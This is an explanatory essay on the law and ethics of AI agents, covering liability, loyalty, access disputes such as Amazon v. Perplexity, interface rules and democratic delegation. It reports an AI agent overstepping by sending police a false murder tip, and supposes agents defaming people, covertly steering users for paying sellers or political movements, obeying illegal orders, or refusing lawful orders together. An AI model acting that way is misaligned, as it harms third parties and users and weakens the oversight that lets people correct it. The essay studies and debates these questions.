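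The design would also create a new risk, because regulators could send compulsory updates to every firm's controls, and a mistaken update could make thousands of agents stop trading at once. Kurshan and colleagues suggest varied and duplicate controls to guard against failures and attacks, but these would help only if they did not all follow the same faulty instruction. The FCA's preference for human decisions is safer in this respect, but people may be too slow to stop a crash that takes minutes.

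The American ban on spoofing in futures markets requires proof that the trader intended to cancel the order, which is hard to get when the trader is a program that nobody told to cheat. Britain's civil rules on market abuse fit such programs better because they can punish trading that gives a false impression of demand, even without proof of intent.

### Political power

Most of these rules protect customers, and a smaller group protects financial stability. None is meant to limit political power, though some may do so indirectly. Mills shares the concern about platform agents that favour some products over others, and competition rules that weakened the platforms' control could also reduce their political influence. Rules on credit broking might matter even more if they stopped agents from steering families into risky loans, given the part household debt played in Hungary.

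Loosemore, who writes about digital government, points out that the regulators' work covers consumers, not citizens using public services. He wants the British government to set its own rules for agents that deal with the state on someone's behalf, before technology companies set them in practice. A mistake over a disability benefit can be harder to correct than a mistaken purchase, and people can't switch to another government.

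The planned framework for agent identity would itself create political risks. Central records would allow surveillance, and a government that controlled a list of approved agents could stop an opposition party's agents from making payments. Letting anyone removed from the list appeal to a court would reduce the second risk.

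## What a general law and ethics of AI agents would need to cover

Companion laws and payment rules each cover only part of what agents do. Two governments started work on more general frameworks in early 2026. In January, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and data in advance, make particular people answerable for it, test and monitor it, and teach users about its limits. In February, the American standards agency, NIST, launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which focuses on security, identity and ways for agents from different companies to work together.

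Both mainly help organisations run agents safely. Neither settles who compensates a stranger an agent has harmed, whether an agent may take money from sellers, or which decisions citizens should keep for themselves. Those are legal and political choices, which technical standards can only help enforce.

### Whose act is it?

An agent's act can count as its principal's for one legal purpose and its provider's for another. If Ana's agent buys a bicycle, American contract law will probably bind her to the purchase. If a company's own chatbot misleads a customer, the company is usually liable. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate Jake Moffatt, who had relied on its chatbot's wrong advice about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

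Harm to outsiders raises a harder problem, because many laws depend on what someone knew or intended. Suppose Ana's agent argues with the bicycle shop over a refund and posts a false claim that the owner, a state senator, sells stolen goods. An American politician who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Neither Ana nor anyone at the provider knew about the post, and the law doesn't treat software as having a state of mind. The senator might have no one she could sue successfully, although she could have sued a human assistant who knowingly wrote the same thing.

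In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions*, Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin (2024) propose judging such cases by objective standards. Courts would ask whether the people who built or used the agent took reasonable care, whatever they intended. Using an AI in place of a human would not reduce the care a person owes.

American judges sometimes define reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 case about a runaway barge. Someone is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent:

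B < P × L

A provider is negligent if it leaves out a precaution whose cost, B, is less than P × L, where P is the probability of harm without the precaution and L is the size of the loss. Suppose one message in 100,000 defames somebody, at an average loss of $5,000. The expected harm is 5 cents per message. If a check that would prevent it costs 2 cents per message, leaving out the check is negligent. If the check costs 8 cents, the provider can leave it out and owe nothing, so the people its agent defames bear the loss.

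Under *strict liability*, the provider would pay in both cases, so it would have a reason to look for a cheaper check. Mihailis Diamantis (2023), in *Employed Algorithms*, reaches a similar result by comparing a company's algorithms to its employees. The company would be liable for harm the algorithms cause if it controlled them and sought to benefit from their work.

Making providers pay for all the harm agents cause is hard to justify, because providers don't control everything agents do. Ana might tell her agent to get the refund by any means, or connect it to a tool that the provider has never seen. It would be fairer to hold the provider responsible for how the agent behaves with the permissions the provider offers, and the principal responsible for harmful instructions and any tools she adds. Someone who runs free agent software on a home computer may have no provider behind her and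 too little money to pay for serious harm. Compulsory insurance, as for drivers, could cover those cases, but only if insurers could find out who was running such agents.

Liability is one of three principles that Kolt proposes for agents. Another is *visibility*, which would let people outside the provider see which agents are in use and what they do. Without it, the senator might never find out whose agent wrote the post. The third is *inclusivity*, meaning that an agent should consider people other than its user. Traditional agency law mostly protects the principal, and Ana's agent served her interests when it made the shop look bad. Inclusivity is the vaguest of the three principles, since people disagree about how much an agent should give up for others. A court could enforce a ban on defamation much more easily than a general duty to consider society.

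### Loyalty and advertising

Suppose Ana's agent finds two bicycles that suit her nephew equally well. One costs $280, and the other costs $295 but its seller pays the agent's provider a $20 commission. The law forbids a human agent from secretly taking such a commission, but it is unclear in most areas whether a provider owes Ana the same duty.

Balkin has long argued that companies that hold a lot of personal data should be "information fiduciaries", with duties of care and loyalty like those of a doctor or lawyer. Agents strengthen his case because they act for people as well as holding their data. A duty of loyalty would also cover covert political influence, which most American companion laws miss. If a political movement bought Ana's companion and secretly used it to discourage her from voting, the movement would break the duty by serving itself at her expense. She would not have to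 prove that it had changed her mind.

In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan and David Pozen object that a company's directors already owe loyalty to its shareholders. When a company earns its money from advertising, shareholders and users want different things, and a vague duty to users may change little while making the company look trustworthy. Khan and Pozen prefer stronger competition and privacy rules.

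A lot of money depends on what an agent shows its user. Fortune (2025) reported that Amazon expected almost $70 billion from advertising that year, mostly from people who click on advertisements while searching for products. An agent that ignored advertisements would threaten this income, which Amazon could protect with an agent of its own.

Lawmakers could require disclosure of commissions, the usual remedy for conflicts of interest, but disclosure has a discouraging record. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people estimated the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers, some of whom earned more when the estimate was too high. When these advisers had to disclose their interest, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not correct enough for the exaggeration. An AI agent might not react to disclosure as those advisers did, but Ana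 could still fail to allow for its bias.

A narrower rule would forbid an agent that spends its principal's money from letting payments from sellers affect its choice. This would be easier to enforce than a general duty. Auditors could test compliance by giving the agent the same errand with and without a commission on offer. But advertising pays for services that poorer people use for free, so the rule could mean that only richer people can afford a loyal agent. A provider could still show the principal a labelled advertisement after the agent had chosen, though it would probably earn less that way.

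### Orders an agent should refuse

A perfectly loyal agent would be dangerous if its principal wanted to break the law. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues call such agents "AI henchmen". They argue that agents in high-stakes settings, especially in government, should refuse to break core parts of constitutional and criminal law, whoever gives the order. Earlier scholars imagined translating a few laws into computer code, but language models can already read laws and reason about them in ordinary language. O'Keefe and colleagues propose imposing legal duties directly on agents, and they compare this step to the invention of the company as a legal person.

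American law forbids the president and White House staff from asking tax officials to audit a particular taxpayer. If AI agents did most of the tax agency's work, an agent that obeyed illegal orders would start such an audit within seconds. A law-following agent would refuse, and the White House would have to find a person willing to start it. This would restore some of the resistance that Lazar and Cuéllar fear governments will lose when they replace officials with obedient software.

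Most unlawful orders are not obviously unlawful. A government that wants an audit will have a lawyer explain why the audit is legal. If the agent must accept that lawyer's opinion, requiring it to obey the law protects nobody, but if it may reject the opinion, a company's software is overruling elected officials on a disputed question of law. An agent could instead pause when a case is unclear and send it to a court or an independent inspector. That would work for an audit but not for an order that must be carried out within a minute, such as one to a soldier or a power station.

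The law can also be unjust. In a country that bans peaceful protest, an agent that follows the law would refuse to help organise a protest. O'Keefe and colleagues reduce this problem by focusing on core laws, but a dictator also decides what counts as criminal.

One answer would be to give agents a conscience, so that they could refuse lawful orders they judged to be wrong. Lazar and Cuéllar mention this possibility and warn that it brings its own risks. When one civil servant refuses an order, her colleagues can still disagree with her, but a thousand agents running on the same model would probably all refuse together. The moral views of one AI company could therefore halt a public service, and the company could also change those views in an update.

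An agent with a conscience might also report a request it refuses, just as American tax officials must report a forbidden request from the White House. Refusal alone is safer, because it leaves the next step to people. The false murder tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police shows what can happen when an agent contacts the authorities without good grounds. A sensible law would therefore allow agents to refuse, require them to record the refusal where an independent inspector can see it, and leave any report to the inspector.

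### Whether an agent may enter a shop that forbids it

Amazon and Perplexity have been fighting over access to Amazon's shop since before Perplexity released its Comet browser in 2025. Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that his company's AI products were not allowed to use the shop. Comet's AI assistant used it anyway when customers asked it to. It also didn't send the line of text that a browser can use to identify an agent, which would have let Amazon block it.

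Amazon sued Perplexity over its AI shopping tool in November 2025 under laws against computer hacking. In its complaint, Amazon called Perplexity's conduct a trespass that "involves code rather than a lockpick", while Perplexity accused Amazon of "bullying", according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025). On 9 March 2026 a federal judge in California ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of customers' Amazon accounts while the case continued. According to the law firm Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), she found that an agent may break the law by entering an account over the website owner's objection, even with the customer's permission. An appeals court suspended her order, then overturned it on 4 August.

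The appeal depended on how Comet works. The browser runs on the customer's own computer and requests pages from Amazon, as any browser would. The assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity, whose servers reply with instructions on where to click. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. Writing for the three judges in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Smith (2026) concluded that it is the customer who "accesses" Amazon, using the assistant as a tool. The federal law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without permission, and that word refers to a person, not a tool.

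The judges also worried that if Perplexity had broken the hacking law, which is mainly a criminal law, a customer who switched on the assistant might have been an accomplice. They found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Only one of the security risks its expert described involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon.

Smith stressed that the court had decided only what counts as access under two hacking laws, on the facts presented at an early stage of the case. Perplexity might still be liable under tort law for its assistant's actions, and Amazon can still set terms of service for its customers. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) likewise concludes that AI companies still face claims over contracts and intellectual property.

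The ruling may also protect only some agent designs. Some agents use a browser on the provider's computers, so those computers contact the shop directly. The judges did not decide whether a company with more control over its agent could be the one that gains access. It would be odd if Ana's rights depended on where her browser ran, since she would give the same instruction and get the same bicycle.

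On 10 September the appeals court rejected another request from Amazon to keep Perplexity out, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reported that Amazon then changed its approach and filed an amended complaint against Perplexity on 21 September that relies on contract law. Amazon had begun blocking Meta's Muse agent the evening before, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported that Amazon planned to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too. The suit against Perplexity is back before the trial court, which has yet to decide whether Amazon's terms can keep agents out.

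Contract law shifts the pressure onto customers. Muse's users now see a message saying that using an unauthorised agent breaks conditions they have accepted. If the customer counts as the one visiting the shop, she may also be the one breaking its rules, and Amazon could close her account.

Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which it thinks should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. It also complains that Muse doesn't identify itself and seems to store customers' login details. Meta says that Muse can use passwords without seeing them. Mondaq reported that Perplexity says Amazon wants to suppress a product that undermines its advertising and its efforts to sell customers more. Both sides may be right, since an agent with a customer's password is a security concern and Amazon has a financial reason to keep out agents that ignore its advertisements. Amazon was meanwhile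 testing its own feature that buys from other retailers' websites.

A right of access for every agent would go too far. A small shop may not be able to handle thousands of automated visitors, and a website funded by advertising could lose its income. But if the largest platforms can exclude any agent they dislike, people will have to use the platforms' own agents, as Kapoor and colleagues fear. The same dispute could arise over social media, where an outside agent might help people choose what they read about politics. A reasonable compromise would require only the largest platforms to admit an agent that identifies itself and acts for a logged-in customer. They could refuse for security reasons if they applied the same test to their own agents. This compromise would not settle how money will change hands between platforms and agents, a question Bishop (2026) raises in *Amazon's fight with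 Meta*.

### Identification and records depend on access

Laws that make agents identify themselves can favour large platforms. In the Amazon case, Amazon can block Comet's assistant once the assistant identifies itself. A duty to identify agents should therefore come with some protection against unfair exclusion, at least on the largest platforms.

How much an agent must disclose about whom it acts for should depend on what it is doing. A bank needs to know that an agent acts for a particular customer, while a news publisher needs to know at most that a visitor to its website is an agent. If agents had to name whom they act for everywhere, people could no longer use them to read about an illness or a banned political party in private.

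The company that holds an AI agent's activity records may be a party to a dispute about what the agent did. Amazon and Perplexity disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly changed how its assistant identified itself after Amazon first managed to block it. Amazon now accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. An activity record that neither company could alter would help a judge decide who is right. The law could require providers to keep such records for consequential actions such as payments, and to seal each entry so that later changes are detectable. A provider could still leave out an embarrassing action undetected, unless the website kept a matching record.

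### Rules for what appears on the screen

A user can act on these protections only if she can see what her agent is doing. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) suggests regulating the interface, as lawmakers already do when they require an unsubscribe link in marketing emails. Interface rules can also force changes to the underlying software. To offer a working "undo" button, for example, a company has to build software that can reverse an action.

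Feng and colleagues examined 22 agent products and found six features that regulators could require:

| Feature | What it gives the user | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Visible plans and actions | She can follow each step and spot mistakes | The displayed reasoning may not match how the model reached its choice; too much detail overwhelms people |
| Interruption and takeover | She can stop the agent or finish the task herself | Stopping halfway may leave a mess |
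| Watch mode | The agent needs her supervision on sensitive pages and captures less of what is on them | She may stop paying attention |
| Personal rules | She decides which actions need her approval | Her rules may be vague, or the agent may nudge her to approve |
| Editable memory | She can correct or delete what the agent has stored about her | Companies can hide the option deep in a menu |
| Visible sandbox | She can see whether the agent is sealed off from the rest of her computer, and whether the seal is holding | A poor measure may reassure her wrongly |

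They recommend starting with the features that companies have the least reason to offer. Many products already display an agent's steps because customers like it, but few show whether a sandbox is still secure. For companions, editable memory may matter most. If Ana heard that a political movement was buying her companion, she could delete what she had told it about her debts and her doubts about the government.

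The study describes designs but doesn't test whether they help people, so it can't show that requiring them would prevent harm. People may also ignore required features. Europe's privacy rules, for example, led to consent banners that many people click away without reading. Feng and colleagues recognize this danger and want researchers to test each requirement on users and outside evaluators to check that features work as described. Safe default settings would probably help more people than another message, because they also protect people who never look closely at the screen.

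None of the listed interface rules would reveal a hidden instruction to promote a political party. The companion's memory could be open to inspection while its owner's instructions stayed secret. The law would have to require disclosure of those instructions, or at least of who had paid for them.

### What people should not hand over

All these rules assume that Ana was entitled to hand the task to an agent. Lazar and Cuéllar reject the idea that she may give an agent any task she could lawfully give a person, because agents' speed, endurance and ability to coordinate go far beyond human limits.

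Many laws implicitly depend on those limits. A landlord may hire a lawyer to sue a tenant, but the cost and effort discourage him from suing all his tenants over minor matters. With an agent, he could file 500 claims overnight. Anyone may ask a public body for documents, and public bodies can cope because most people rarely ask. Thousands of agents coordinating their requests could overwhelm a small council, even if each request was lawful.

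This is a strong argument for limits on quantity, such as fees that rise after the tenth claim, but it doesn't show that agents should stay out of any area altogether. If the landlord files two well-founded claims a year, it hardly matters whether a lawyer or an agent prepared them.

Lazar and Cuéllar make a separate argument for reserving some parts of democracy for humans. They follow the political theorist Mark Warren, who identifies three tasks for democratic institutions: including the people entitled to take part, forming a shared agenda and will, and making collective decisions. Agents may help with each task, but Lazar and Cuéllar think citizens have to do the essential part themselves.

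*Inclusion* matters both to the people included and to those who include them. When a town invites its deaf residents to a meeting, the residents gain a chance to speak and be heard, and their neighbours fulfil a duty by listening. If an AI agent predicted the residents' views instead, the residents would not have been included, even if every prediction were correct.

In *agenda-setting*, discussion can change what people want. Ana may arrive at a meeting determined to keep a parking space but, after meeting parents from the school, leave more interested in a safe crossing. If agents had combined everyone's existing wishes beforehand, nobody would have met the parents, and the parking space might have taken priority.

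*Collective decisions* create losers, who need a reason to accept the result. Anyone can understand a vote of 5,200 to 4,800 and ask for a recount. If a model predicted that 52% of residents would support a plan after careful thought, the other 48% could not check the calculation. Publishing the model's internal numbers would not help, since no citizen could follow them.

Lazar and Cuéllar are persuasive about collective decisions, but inclusion is more complicated. They call representation by an agent an "ersatz substitute" for taking part. That may be true, but people who work nights, look after relatives or speak the local language badly would often have no say without an agent. For them, a substitute can be better than nothing, as long as officials keep inviting people to take part. Democracies already let people delegate a lot to parties and campaign groups that they hardly follow.

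### Voting with help

The rules on assisted voting suggest how the law might treat AI agents that help people vote. American law lets voters who need help because of blindness, disability or difficulty with reading choose almost anyone to assist them, but not their employer or an officer of their union, who might pressure them. An agent that reads a ballot aloud and marks the candidate the voter names would do what a human helper does. The voter still makes the decision, so Lazar and Cuéllar's argument gives no reason to forbid it. The law could exclude agents whose provider has a stake in the election, much as it excludes employers.

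Proxy voting is a harder test of their view. British law lets a voter appoint someone else to vote for her, but one proxy can act for no more than four people. A popular AI agent could act for millions. We wouldn't call it an election if one person cast that many votes, or if one company's software did.

Even unintended mistakes could skew an election more if they came from one agent than from many human helpers. Suppose 10 million people vote with help, and 1% of their ballots are marked for the wrong one of two candidates. With many separate human helpers, the 100,000 mistakes would tend to cancel out, typically leaving one candidate with about √100,000, or 316, more mistaken ballots than the other. If all the voters used the same agent and its fault always favoured one candidate, that candidate would get all 100,000. Voters should therefore be able to check a marked ballot before they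 cast it, and no agent should cast one by itself.

A recommendation lies between these cases. If Ana asks an agent which candidate shares her views on housing, she is using it as people have always used newspapers and well-informed friends. If she always votes as it suggests without asking why, she has effectively handed over the decision. The law can't reasonably stop her, just as it can't reasonably stop a man from always voting as his wife does. But it can require the agent's provider to disclose any political payments, and it can keep alternatives available.

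### Speaking through an agent

Delegated advocacy raises similar problems of scale. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million public comments on rules for internet providers. New York's attorney general found in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. Companies in the broadband industry funded a campaign that produced millions of the fakes, and one college student submitted more than seven million on the other side. This didn't require language models, but agents could now make each comment different and well argued, so officials would find the fakes much harder to recognise.

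A ban on using agents to write to public bodies would be hard to enforce and would mostly hurt people who need help writing. If Ana tells her agent what she thinks of a new tram line, reads its draft and sends it to the council, the submission is hers. If the agent works out what she would probably think and sends the council 300 comments a year that she never sees, the council learns more about the agent than about Ana. A public body could accept help with drafting but require a person to approve each submission. It could also count people instead of messages and publish the number.

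A tired Ana might approve everything her agent put in front of her, and no identity check would detect that. But requiring approval would at least limit each person to what they could plausibly look at, which restores some of the friction public consultations have always relied on. For the most important decisions, a council could also invite randomly chosen residents to meet in person. Agents could summarize and translate for them, but the residents would argue and vote themselves.
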